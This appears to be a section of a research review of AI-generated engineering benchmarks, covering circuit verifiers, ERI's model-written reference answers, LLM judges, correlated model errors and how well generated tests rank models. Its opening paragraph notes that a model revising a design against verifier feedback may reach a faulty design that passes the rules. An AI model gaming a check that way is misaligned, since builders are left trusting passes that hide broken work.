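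False passes are a bigger concern when a model can revise its work repeatedly. A model that keeps changing a design until the program stops reporting errors may fix the circuit or find a faulty version that the rules don't cover. Builders who give models a verifier's feedback should audit the final designs, not just the first attempts.

Even a perfect verdict from either program would leave much of a real board untested. Zou and colleagues' verifier can't check whether an amplifier has the right gain, because it never simulates the circuit. Qiu and colleagues' simulation can measure the gain, but only for components that behave as their models predict. Neither program checks where the parts sit, how the copper traces run, whether a chip overheats or whether one circuit interferes with another. Zou and colleagues did take a 5,000-watt power converter from an accepted schematic to a manufactured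 prototype, but the layout and fabrication were done outside their system, and one converter is weak evidence about the other designs the system accepted.

### What engineers still have to supply

Unlike a mistake in a handwritten item, which spoils one question, a mistake in a template spoils every item that depends on it. The risk is greatest when changing the values changes which formula applies. Suppose a template adds a diode across the lower resistor of the original 1,000-ohm and 2,000-ohm divider. In a simple model, the diode does nothing until its voltage reaches 0.7 volts and then holds the voltage there. With a 1-volt source, the output is 0.667 volts, so the diode makes no difference. With a 3-volt source, the divider formula gives 2 volts, but the diode holds the output at 0.7. A program that always uses the divider formula would produce a wrong reference answer for every source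 above 1.05 volts.

Checking the program's arithmetic wouldn't reveal this, because 3 × 2,000/3,000 is 2. A simulator would reveal it if the builder tested values on both sides of the threshold. For subjects without a convenient simulator, someone has to work through at least one version of each route to the solution.

Good templates need a lot of checking, as Gull and colleagues found. They ran every template 500 times to test its arithmetic and format, and then had three language models look for errors. After revisions, 147 of the 150 templates passed the models' review. Three experts in each branch then solved one version of every template by hand before seeing its answer, and a majority rejected 15 of the 147. Gull and colleagues had also hidden four faulty templates in each branch to test the experts, and every expert caught all four.

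The experts took six rounds to approve everything. One of their last objections was to a problem about compressing organic compounds, where the calculation was correct but the compounds would have decomposed at the temperatures given.

The six rounds involved 606 solutions worked by hand. At an assumed 20 minutes each and $100 an hour, they would cost about $20,000, or $135 per template and $9 for each of the 2,250 problems. The price per template better reflects the cost of the precision, for the same reason that CIRCUIT's 510 items count as only about 160. These figures exclude the experts' time for writing the templates.

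Verifiers need expert work too. For HWE-Bench, experts built a working reference circuit and a test script for each task. If that took four hours per task at $100 an hour, the 300 tasks would cost $120,000, as much as writing the 200-item benchmark assumed earlier. After that, each new model costs almost nothing to grade, so the investment pays off only if the builder tests many models or uses the benchmark for a long time. PCBSchemaGen reuses more of the work across tasks, because one set of rules serves all 227 tasks and each chip needs only one entry. A language model drafts those entries from the datasheets, but people had to repair some of them, which raised the F1 score for the drafted rules from 0.86 to 0.98 on a sample of 482 pins.

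Models can write the templates as well, and the largest example is in mathematics. For EternalMath, Ma and colleagues collected about 400 recent research papers and had language models find theorems that give a way to calculate something. The models turned each theorem into a template with allowed ranges for its variables, then into a Python program that computes the answer. One template involves a prime number n, and for n = 181 the answer has 384 digits. Ma and colleagues kept two or three templates per paper, 891 in total, and experts audited 100 problems. If each problem took two hours at $100 an hour, the audit would cost $20,000, or about $22 per template. The comparable figure for EngTrace is $135, but its checks covered every template.

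The low price depends on choosing suitable theorems. Ma and colleagues excluded results that only prove something exists, since a program can't compute an answer from them. Engineering benchmarks are restricted in a similar way. EngTrace contains examination-style problems because its programs must be able to calculate every step, and CircuitSense's generators produce only problems they can solve with algebra.

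Much engineering work falls outside those limits. Engineers have to decide what a customer's vague request requires, choose between a cheaper part and a more reliable one, and explain to a colleague why a prototype fails. A program can check some consequences of these decisions once an engineer has turned them into numbers, such as a maximum cost or a minimum gain. But choosing those numbers is part of the job the benchmark is supposed to test, and a template that states them in the question leaves that part untested.

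## Whether model-written reference answers can be trusted

No program can calculate the right answer to a question about why a pump keeps failing or which of two materials better suits a job. To include such questions in a benchmark without paying experts, its developers need a language model to write the reference answers too. In *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) describe a test in which a model wrote every question and reference answer. They give four arguments for using it without human-verified answers, and offer their method as a template for other fields where expert answers cost too much.

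### How ERI works

ERI divides nine engineering fields into 55 subdomains, which range from circuits and power systems to corrosion and wildland fire. Each subdomain has seven types of task (definition, explanation, calculation, comparison, design, troubleshooting and "code") at three levels (undergraduate, graduate and professional), which makes a grid of 1,155 cells. GPT-5 Mini wrote 50 question-and-answer pairs for each cell, five at a time, for a total of 57,750. Because every cell has the same number of pairs, no popular topic dominates the score, and a user can see whether a model calculates well but troubleshoots badly.

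One of the seven types, "code", is ambiguous. One table in the paper describes these tasks as guidance on codes and standards, while another describes them as small programs. The type accounts for 8,250 of the pairs.

A program then removed records with missing fields, exact duplicates, and texts that were too short or too long. An optional step can also remove questions that are close in meaning. These filters don't check whether the engineering is correct. The released files contain 53,429 pairs, so the filters presumably removed the other 4,321. Finally, GPT-5.1 rated the quality of a random 10% of the remaining pairs on a five-point scale. Only this step could have caught a wrong answer, and the paper doesn't report the ratings.

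Naser and colleagues tested seven models on a stratified sample of about 10% of the items. Three LLM judges (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3) compared each reply with the question and reference answer, then scored it from 1 (incorrect or irrelevant) to 5 (excellent). A model's score on an item is the average of the three. The judges made 115,962 judgments, which works out to 5,522 items per model.

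| Model tested | Company | Mean score | Other roles of the company's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 4.48 | Wrote all items, rated a sample, one judge |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 4.31 | One judge |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | 4.30 | None |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 3.81 | One judge |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 3.75 | None |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | 3.27 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Meta | 2.96 | None |

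Every model scored lowest on design questions, and definitions were the easiest. Professional questions were easier than graduate ones. The 95% interval for GPT-5's score runs from 4.470 to 4.496, but it covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Wrong reference answers could shift the score by much more than the width of that interval.

### Errors that favour some models

Errors in ERI's reference answers can change how models rank. For one low-pass filter question, the generator model left out 2π and stored 20,000 ohms instead of 3,183, so a model that makes the same mistake scores higher on that question than one that answers correctly. Naser and colleagues argue that systematic errors affect all models equally and leave the ranking intact, because ERI only compares models with one another. This would be true if every model responded to a wrong reference in the same way.

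Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong. Model A correctly answers 92% of the items with correct references and matches the wrong reference on 10% of the others. Model B correctly answers 90% of the items with correct references but matches the wrong reference on 60% of the others. A scores 87.9% and B scores 88.5%, so the benchmark ranks B higher even though A is better at the items with correct references.

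Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested a similar situation with multiple-choice questions, using one model's answers as the answer key and rescoring the other models against it. Models less accurate than the one that wrote the key scored too high, especially if they came from the same company. More accurate models scored too low, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the key was wrong. A key written by GPT-5 Mini could therefore overstate the scores of weaker models and understate the scores of stronger ones.

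ERI's judges could in principle have ignored a wrong reference and marked the reply on its merits. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested how judges handle wrong references in *Judging Against the Reference*. They swapped correct reference answers for wrong ones and had 13 models grade replies to general-knowledge and science questions. When the wrong reference was plausible, GPT-4.1, the larger relative of one of ERI's judges, accepted 76% to 90% of the replies that shared the error, depending on the dataset, and rejected 88% to 99% of the correct ones. Other models relied more on their own knowledge. On the science questions, Qwen-2.5-72B accepted 59% of the correct replies even though the reference contradicted them.

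Shared errors can distort ERI's ranking only to a limited extent, because a single item can separate two models by at most 4 points. They could explain GPT-5's whole lead of 0.17 over Claude Sonnet 4 only if at least 4.25% of the reference answers were wrong in GPT-5's favour, which is a realistic error rate for model-written answers. To explain its lead of 1.52 over Llama 3.1 8B, at least 38% would have to be wrong in its favour, which is very unlikely. ERI's division into strong, middling and weak models is therefore probably sound, but the order at the top is uncertain.

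### Independence of the writer, the models tested and the judges

According to Naser and colleagues, the generator model, the tested models and the judges share no training pipeline, so no single system wrote, answered and graded the questions. No single model did all three, but OpenAI's models together did. GPT-5 Mini wrote the items, GPT-5.1 rated a sample of them, GPT-5 took the test and came first, and GPT-4.1 Mini was one of the judges. The other two judges came from Anthropic and Mistral, which also had models in the test.

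This overlap could matter because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), which measured similarity by how far two models' mistakes coincide, found that LLM judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. ERI's ranking stayed the same whichever of the three judges Naser and colleagues used, so a Mistral judge's bias towards similar models can't by itself explain why Mistral 7B beat Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times its size. But all three judges compared replies with the same GPT-5 Mini answers, so their agreement doesn't rule out an advantage for models that resemble GPT-5 Mini.

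Choosing models from more companies would help only a little, because most of the overlap in wrong answers also occurs between models from different companies. In Kim and colleagues' data, the average rate of agreement on wrong answers was 42% on one leaderboard and 60% on another. After adjustment for the models' accuracy, the rate was only 7 and 2 percentage points higher, respectively, for two models from the same company than for other pairs.

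### How often models make the same mistake

The third argument is based on agreement between models. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 all scored at least 4.0 on 68.8% of the items. Naser and colleagues infer that the references for these items are sound, because if a reference answer were wrong, at least one of the three models would have given a different answer and lost marks. This argument is weaker the more often strong models make the same mistake.

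Kim and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 questions, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors coincided, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

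These rates could arise without any shared weakness, because some wrong options are tempting to everybody and some answer keys are wrong. If the key is wrong, two models that give the correct answer count as making the same mistake. Such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's apparent errors than of a weak model's.

Models agree on wrong answers more often than the general appeal of those answers can explain. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had 38 models answer every question in ten benchmarks five times. For each pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how strongly each question's wrong answers attract models in general, and subtracted the agreement this would produce. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the remaining agreement averaged 0.17 for pairs whose writing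 was most alike in structure, and still 0.09 for pairs whose writing was least alike.

Faulty answer keys don't seem to be the main cause of shared errors either, at least for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, so by the same correction that applies to related test questions, thirty answers from different models are worth only 1.65 independent ones. An audit marked 5.5% of the answer key as possibly wrong, but removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only about 5%.

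The closest evidence on current models is about judging replies. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two replies. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three votes were worth about 1.4 independent ones. With that correlation and an error rate of 8%, when one judge is wrong, a given second judge is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent.

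Wrong labels may have inflated that correlation. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the labels at random and found almost no effect on the correlation among ten small judges. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs. For a judge that is wrong on only 8%, a few wrong labels could account for much of the apparent shared error.

In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed what students had misunderstood in 100 excerpts from maths tutoring. On a scale that corrects for chance, the models' agreement with one another was 0.76 to 0.78, but their agreement with the labels that two human raters had settled on was only 0.52 to 0.60. The models also agreed with one another more than the two raters had before discussing their differences. A benchmark builder who saw only the agreement between models would have thought the models' labels were much better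 than they were.

Whether agreement can be trusted also depends on the kind of mistake. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026) shows that a wrong answer can get strong agreement only if the errors concentrate on a single value. Agreement therefore protects well against random arithmetic slips, which scatter over many values, but poorly against forgetting the 2π, which always gives 20,000 ohms. The paper studies repeated answers to the same problem presented in different forms. When the most common answer was wrong, the errors were typically spread over the equivalent of only 1.3 to 1.5 values. Conceptual mistakes, which matter most in engineering, are probably the ones that models will agree on.

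Treating a consensus as the truth also distorts comparisons between models. *A systematic comparison of Large Language Models for automated assignment assessment* (2025), which had models grade programming assignments, calls this circular, because models that resemble the group look accurate and an outlier scores worse even when it is right. The paper adds that a consensus can still be a reasonable reference if the human grades are unreliable. This is a fair point, given how many expert-written answers in Humanity's Last Exam turned out to be wrong.

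So the agreement in ERI is evidence that the reference answers are correct, but weaker evidence than Naser and colleagues suppose. If, as before, 5% of the reference answers are wrong, and each of the three strong models independently shared an error 20% of the time, all three would share it in fewer than 1 case in 100. The 68.8% of items with high scores would then contain almost no wrong answers. If all three instead shared an error 30% of the time, about 2.2% of the high-scoring items would have wrong answers, which is less than half the rate for the whole benchmark. About 11% of the other items, which make up 31% of the benchmark, would also have wrong answers.

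### The 1.7% figure

To estimate how many reference answers were wrong, Naser and colleagues counted the items on which the strong models scored 3.0 or less. They reasoned that if a reference was wrong, a strong model would answer correctly and lose marks for contradicting it. Only 1.7% of items scored that low, and they call this an upper bound on hallucinated answers in the benchmark.

The share of low scores would be an upper bound on the share of wrong references if every wrong reference produced a low score, but some may not. The strong models may make the same error as the reference. The judges may overlook the reference, as Qwen-2.5-72B often did, or deduct only a point for a wrong final number in an otherwise good explanation. The threshold for a low score also depends on the judges, since Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an average score of 3.43 and Mistral Small 3 gave 4.13.

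The true share of wrong reference answers is

```
e = f × t / s
```

where f is the share of items flagged (here 1.7%), t is the share of flagged items whose reference is really wrong, and s is the share of all wrong references that the check flags.

| Share of wrong references that the check flags | True error rate if every flag is right | True error rate if half the flags are right |
|---|---|---|
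| 100% | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 3.4% | 1.7% |
| 25% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 17% | 8.5% |

If the strong models avoid half of the errors in the references, and the judges then give a score low enough to trigger a flag half of the time, the check flags a quarter of the wrong references. The true error rate would then be nearly 7%, assuming every flag is correct.

Most of the flags may well be right. In Ansari and colleagues' audit of three physics benchmarks drawn from public sources, physicists examined 152 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed at every attempt. They blamed the benchmark or its grading in 148 cases and the model in four. On the undergraduate set, 18 of the 22 questions they examined had a faulty problem statement or reference answer. A low score from a strong model is therefore a good reason to check a question. But the physicists didn't check the questions on these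 benchmarks that the model had passed, so their audit gives no estimate of how many wrong reference answers would be missed by checking only low-scoring questions.

Other automatic checks miss many flawed questions. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) looked for flaws using the probabilities that models assign to each answer option. Experts had found nine flaws among 373 of the questions, and the automatic signals caught two to four of them. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), which looks for odd patterns in models' answers, found that no single method detects every invalid question in a set of school maths problems. These checks work differently from ERI's, and the first was tested against only nine known flaws, so the results make a detection rate of a quarter plausible but don't establish it.

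Naser and colleagues also report that small models outscored the strong ones on fewer than 0.1% of items. They consider such reversals the clearest sign of a hallucinated reference. But a reversal occurs only if the small models make the same mistake as GPT-5 Mini and the strong ones avoid it. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of leading judges and those of small open ones. Reversals would therefore be rare even if many references were wrong.

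Experts have scored model-written engineering answers, but their scores don't show how often the answers are wrong. For *AI University* (2025), Shojaei, Gulati and colleagues had GPT-4o write 4,648 question-and-answer pairs from a textbook, lectures and assignments on the finite element method, which engineers use to simulate stress, heat and flow. Experts scored 200 of the pairs from 0 to 3 for technical correctness, completeness and relevance to the course. The average was 2.64, which Shojaei and colleagues considered good enough for training data. A few badly wrong answers or many slightly incomplete ones could produce the same average.

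If 5% of ERI's reference answers were wrong, as assumed above, about 276 of the 5,522 tested items would be affected. But GPT-5 scored 2 or less on only 0.1% of items, or about six. Far fewer than 5% of GPT-5 Mini's reference answers may be wrong, GPT-5 may make most of the same errors, or the judges may seldom give such a low score to a well-written reply. ERI's published results are consistent with all three explanations.

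### How large an expert audit needs to be

Naser and colleagues describe ERI as a controlled stress test, warn against using its scores as a substitute for expert review, and plan a human-verified subset for the next version. But they go further in their conclusion, where they credit leading models with "near-expert performance" in all nine fields. No experts took the test, so that claim depends on the reference answers being right.

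Engineers could test whether the model-written answers are reliable by checking a random sample, stratified so that it includes items from every field, task type and level in proportion to their numbers. There are 189 combinations, so about 200 items are enough to include nearly all of them. Each engineer should work out an answer before seeing the stored one, because a fluent wrong answer is easy to accept. A second engineer should settle doubtful cases, especially in design, where an answer can differ from the engineer's own and still be acceptable.

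The earlier formula for a score's margin of error also gives the number of items to audit if we replace the model's accuracy with the expected share of wrong reference answers.

| Expected share of wrong answers | Items for a margin of 3 points | Items for 2 points | Items for 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84 | 189 | 753 |
| 5% | 203 | 457 | 1,825 |
| 10% | 385 | 865 | 3,458 |

A small audit could settle the dispute over the 1.7% figure. In a sample of 200 items, engineers would expect to find three or four wrong answers if the true rate is 1.7%, and about 14 if it is 6.8%. Chance would seldom hide a difference that large. If they found no wrong answers in 175 items, they could say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.7%. Checking 200 items once, at 20 minutes an item and $100 an hour, would cost about $6,700.

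The error rate for the whole benchmark could be low even if the rate in one field is high. Estimating the rate in each of the nine fields to within 3 percentage points, assuming it is about 5%, would take about 1,830 items in total and cost about $61,000.

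## Whether generated tests are as hard and rank models the same way

Even if an audit found every answer correct, a generated test could still be too easy or rank models differently from a human-written test. Several research groups have checked for both problems by running the same models on both kinds of test. Their results range from almost perfect agreement to a partly reversed order.

### What a rank correlation measures

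Most of these studies compare the two orders with Spearman's rank correlation. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EvalBuilder*, explain the calculation. They replace each score with the model's rank, give tied models the average of the ranks they occupy, and compute the ordinary correlation between the two lists. The result is 1 if the orders match, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Without ties, it equals

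```
1 − 6 × D / (n × (n² − 1))
```

where n is the number of models and D is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks.

Two tests can correlate highly and still disagree about which model is best, the error that matters most to somebody choosing a model. If they rank 12 models identically except that the top two swap places, the rank correlation is still 0.993. If five neighbouring pairs swap, it is 0.965.

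A generated test can also rank models correctly but give them the wrong scores, for instance by adding 20 points to every model's score. Zhu and colleagues have AI agents build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks, and they measure the gap in scores separately from the ranking. They also hide some models from the agent until it submits its test. An agent that revises its tasks until ten known models are ranked correctly may have built a test that works only for those ten.

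### Two reading tests, each written twice

For *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović used GPT-4 Turbo to recreate two human-written reading tests. One, CondaQA, tests whether a model understands what a negation implies. In one passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use the guitar afterwards. Each question comes with four versions of its passage: the original, a paraphrase, one where the negation applies to something else (the fire now destroys the guitar too), and one without the negation. A model gets credit for the full set only if it answers correctly for all four versions. The other test, DROP, requires counting, adding or comparing quantities in a passage.

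Gill and colleagues needed many rounds of prompting to get valid questions from GPT-4 Turbo. The original instructions for human writers worked badly as prompts, so the team wrote new ones. They had the model write eight questions per passage, then used further model calls to pick the first one that met every requirement. In final samples of roughly 100 questions per dataset, one researcher judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid.

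Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated and human-written items in random order. They preferred the generated version more often in five of six comparisons, usually by a small margin. For CondaQA questions, the count was 11 to 10, with 10 ties. Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the definitions more literally.

Most models also found them easier. On DROP, the average score of five models rose from 61 out of 100 on the human-written questions to 82 on the generated ones, while the order of the models stayed exactly the same. On CondaQA the order changed a great deal. These are the shares of full bundles that each model solved:

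| Model | Human-written | Rank | Generated | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 51.2% | 1 | 36.4% | 5 |
| o3-mini | 41.9% | 2 | 52.3% | 1 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 39.5% | 3.5 | 45.5% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.5% | 3.5 | 38.6% | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 37.2% | 5 | 47.7% | 2 |

Llama falls from first place to last. The differences in rank are 4, 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 3, so D is 26.5 and the short formula gives -0.33. The full calculation, which allows for the tie, gives -0.36. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated tests can't yet replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

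The sample is too small to support strong conclusions, with 44 generated bundles and, judging by the percentages, 43 human-written ones. On the human-written set, the models in second through last place solved 18, 17, 17 and 16 bundles. If GPT-4o had solved two more, the correlation would have been -0.11, and without Llama it would have been +0.32. Llama went from 22 bundles to 16, and chance alone would produce a change that large about one time in six.

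The evidence that generated questions are easier is stronger, but some of the extra difficulty of the human-written questions may come from ambiguity. Gill and colleagues kept a generated item only if at least two of three people agreed on its answer, and they did not put the human-written items through the same filter again. Ambiguity can't account for most of the extra difficulty on CondaQA, since people solve 81.6% of that test's bundles.

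The DROP gap depends on which human-written questions are used. Gill and colleagues used questions that other researchers had chosen for adding an extra reasoning step, and GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them. It scored 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test and 84.8 on the generated version. So the questions GPT-4 Turbo generated may have been about as hard as ordinary DROP questions and easier only than an unusually hard selection.

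The human check cost $1,744 for 1,242 answers from 59 people, or $1.40 an answer, and these were reading questions that people could answer without being engineers.

### Studies that found close agreement

*LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest agreement. Its system, BenchMaker, has GPT-4o mini write multiple-choice questions from a short description of the skill to test, checking each part as it goes. The model then answers its own question several times. If its most common answer differs from the answer stored with the question, it compares the two solutions and chooses between them. BenchMaker also estimates difficulty from the share of attempts that disagree with the stored answer. It shows the model the hardest questions so far as examples and prompts it to write a harder one.

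Yuan, Feng and colleagues compared the results with three human-made tests: MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) and HellaSwag, which tests common sense. Across 12 models, the average rank correlation was 0.966. The hardest fifth of the generated maths questions was about as hard as the hardest fifth of MATH, with average error rates of 77% and 75%.

Most of this depends on the extra steps. When GPT-4o mini wrote questions from a prompt alone, the ordinary correlation between scores on the generated maths test and on MATH was 0.69, compared with 0.94 for the full system. The simpler versions also looked harder than they were. Correcting the stored answers lowered the error rate on the hardest questions from 63% to 52%, probably because models had been losing marks for right answers. Six of the 80 questions that the researchers checked by hand still had a wrong answer or no correct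 option.

*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with the same lead author, found much weaker agreement. It used BenchMaker with seven different generator models, and the ordinary correlation with the same three human-made tests averaged between 0.65 and 0.79. It also used 50 questions per subject instead of 500, ranked a different group of models, and included the generators in that group. The figure of 0.966 is best read as a result for one generator and one group of 12 models.

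In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had models write questions from documents. Their system splits a document into sections, asks a model to list the topics in each, and has it write one question per topic with an answer and a justification. To test the method, they took passages from 12 question-answering datasets, so that each passage already had a human-written question.

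With multiple-choice questions from five generators mixed together, the rank correlation over 13 models was 0.91. With questions from a single generator, it ranged widely, from 0.92 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.74 for gemma-3-12b and 0.25 for the small Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 mini is a stronger model, but its questions included so much detail that nearly every model answered nearly all of them correctly, and its correlation was 0.75. For open-ended questions, the mixture's correlation was lower, at 0.61.

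Llama 4 Maverick had rewritten the human-written questions in this comparison so that they made sense without the passage, and had added wrong options where none existed. It was also the generator with the highest agreement on multiple-choice questions. Majurski and Matuszek tried two other models for the rewriting and found minimal differences, so Maverick's role in the rewriting probably doesn't fully explain its high agreement.

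Majurski and Matuszek also rebuilt six subjects of MMLU-Pro from open textbooks, without using its questions. The rank correlation between models' scores on the two tests was 0.83, which is high for sets of questions that cover different topics. They judged 111 of 120 generated items fully correct, an error rate of 7.5%, the same as in BenchMaker's sample of 80. They say the method isn't yet suitable for the most capable models.

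Two papers compare difficulty more narrowly. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) tests how well models grade mathematical proofs. Models did somewhat worse on the human-made part than on the synthetic part, though their results on the two correlated at 0.89. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026) includes cases in which a company's documents contradict each other. Thirteen models recognised 36% of the conflicts in 27 natural cases and 32% in 282 synthetic ones, a difference that chance could explain. Their answers were clearly less faithful to the documents in the synthetic cases. Generated items are therefore often easier than human-made ones, but not always.

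### Choosing a setting and choosing a model

The same generated questions can be good for one decision and bad for another. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) examined retrieval systems, which look up passages in a document collection and pass them to a language model with the user's question. An engineering firm might use one to search its datasheets. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each of four document collections, and the researchers compared each set with 94 to 100 human-written questions on the same collection.

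In the first experiment, the language model stayed the same while the retrieval settings varied, such as whether the system passes on one passage, five or ten. Kendall's rank correlation was used to compare how the generated and real tests ranked these settings. It is the number of pairs that both tests put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The average correlation was 0.84 for one way of scoring answers, which means the tests agreed on about 92% of pairs, and 0.67 for two others. It was only 0.08 for a measure of whether the most relevant passages came first. A single passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, but often not enough for a real one.

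The next experiment fixed the settings and compared five language models. This time, the generated and human-written questions often ranked the models differently, and for some combinations of dataset and scoring method the correlation was negative.

Van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were simpler and more specific than those people ask, and that this affects a choice between models more than a choice between settings. Every system in the first experiment used the same model and wrote in the same style. In the second experiment, the five models' styles differed, and one of the models, GPT-4o, had also written the questions. The human-written tests may also favor one model, because the reference answers in two of the collections were a company assistant's replies, edited by experts.

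### Why the results conflict

Apart from Majurski and Matuszek's comparison of generators, these studies don't isolate the possible causes, so much of the explanation has to be inference.

The spread of ability among the models probably matters most. Suppose two tests measure exactly the same skill. Sampling error alone still lowers the expected correlation between their scores to

```
s² / (s² + e²)
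```

where s is the standard deviation of the models' true scores and e is the standard error of each measured score. For two tests of equal size and scores near 50%, this gives:

| Spread of true scores (s) | 100 items per test | 1,000 items per test |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 10 points | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 5 points | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 2 points | 0.14 | 0.62 |

A correlation of 0.9 between scores on generated and human-written tests is easier to get when the models differ widely in ability than when they are close. Majurski and Matuszek's 13 models ranged from one with 3 billion parameters to GPT-4.1. Gill and colleagues' five models had scores on the human-written bundles with a standard deviation of 5.5 points, which is less than the standard error of about 7.5 points that each score has with 43 bundles. Scores on two human-written tests of that size might have correlated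 just as poorly.

Difficulty matters mainly when scores are near the maximum. Models scored about 20 points higher on the generated DROP questions, but their order did not change because their scores were still far enough apart. GPT-4.1 mini's questions left almost no gap between the models' scores, which is the problem that defenders of expert-written items warn about.

Source documents help with the answers, since the generator can copy facts instead of recalling them, but they don't seem to guarantee the right kind of question. Gill and colleagues, Majurski and Matuszek, and van Elburg and colleagues all gave the generator the same material the human questions drew on, and got very different levels of agreement. In the retrieval study, the generated questions didn't match what people wanted to know.

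Majurski and Matuszek used the same method with every generator and got correlations from 0.25 to 0.92, so the choice of generator clearly matters. Smaller differences between generators could be due to chance, because with 13 models, a correlation of 0.80 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.45 to 0.94.

### An electronics test written by Gemini

Nearly all this evidence comes from reading comprehension, general knowledge, school mathematics and company documents, and none of these studies compares generated circuit problems with expert-written ones on the same topics. The results might not hold for circuit problems, especially those that a program generates. The random circuits in CircuitSense were far harder for models than textbook circuits, the opposite of what Gill and colleagues found for reading.

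The closest engineering example is *TMIQ* (2025), a benchmark for electronic test and measurement. Olowe and Chitnis had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 3,000 questions from 19 books on subjects such as amplifiers, radio circuits and instrumentation. Each question has one answer stored as correct and about 20 wrong ones, some only slightly wrong. The tested model ranks them all and scores a point if it puts the stored answer first. Olowe and Chitnis also wrote 101 questions by hand, each asking for the exact command that makes a particular oscilloscope do something.

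Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the generated questions and GPT-4o on the handwritten ones. This is weak evidence about whether the generated questions are fair, because the two parts test different skills, such as recognising the best explanation of how an amplifier works and writing a line of code for an instrument. The handwritten part is also small, so its top score of 73% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

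A better comparison is possible for five of the models, because Olowe and Chitnis also list their scores on MMLU-Pro's engineering questions.

| Model | Gemini-written questions | MMLU-Pro engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.5% | 61.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.1% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 24.9% | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.1% | 39.4% |

The rank correlation is 0.6, and a random ordering of five models would match or exceed that 17.5% of the time. Both Gemini models beat GPT-4o on the Gemini-written questions but score below it on MMLU-Pro. Those questions may favour Gemini models, but a difference in topics could also explain the result.

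Olowe and Chitnis also generated tests with other models and found that models generally scored higher on tests written by a model from their own family. Even so, Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat both Gemini models on a Gemini-written test.

Gemini 1.5 Pro picked its own stored answer as the best only a quarter of the time. Such low scores may mean that the questions are very hard, but they may also mean that some of the 20 "wrong" answers are as good as the stored one. Olowe and Chitnis acknowledge that expert review may be necessary.

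### How large the advantage is, and where it comes from

Yuan, Li and colleagues measured the advantage that seven models had on tests they generated themselves. They divided each model's score by the average score of a reference group, once on the model's own test and once on a human-made one, and took the difference. The difference averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in general knowledge. If the reference group averages 60%, a difference of 0.103 adds about 6 points to a model's score, which is enough to change the order of models with similar scores.

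They then changed one part of a test at a time to find the cause of the favouritism. A model's advantage in mathematics was 0.021 when it only reworded human-written questions, 0.025 when it chose the questions but another model reworded and answered them, and 0.092 when it supplied only the answer key to human-written questions. Most of the favouritism therefore came from wrong reference answers that the model repeated when it took the test. If the same holds in engineering, there should be much less favouritism in a test whose answers come from a simulator, even if a model writes the questions.

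Gill and colleagues' results also show a hint of favouritism. On CondaQA bundles, the three OpenAI models gained an average of 9 points on the test written by GPT-4 Turbo, while the other two models lost an average of 8. On DROP, however, both groups gained about 21 points. People had checked the answers in both cases, so wrong answer keys probably don't explain the CondaQA result. The small sample is a likelier explanation.

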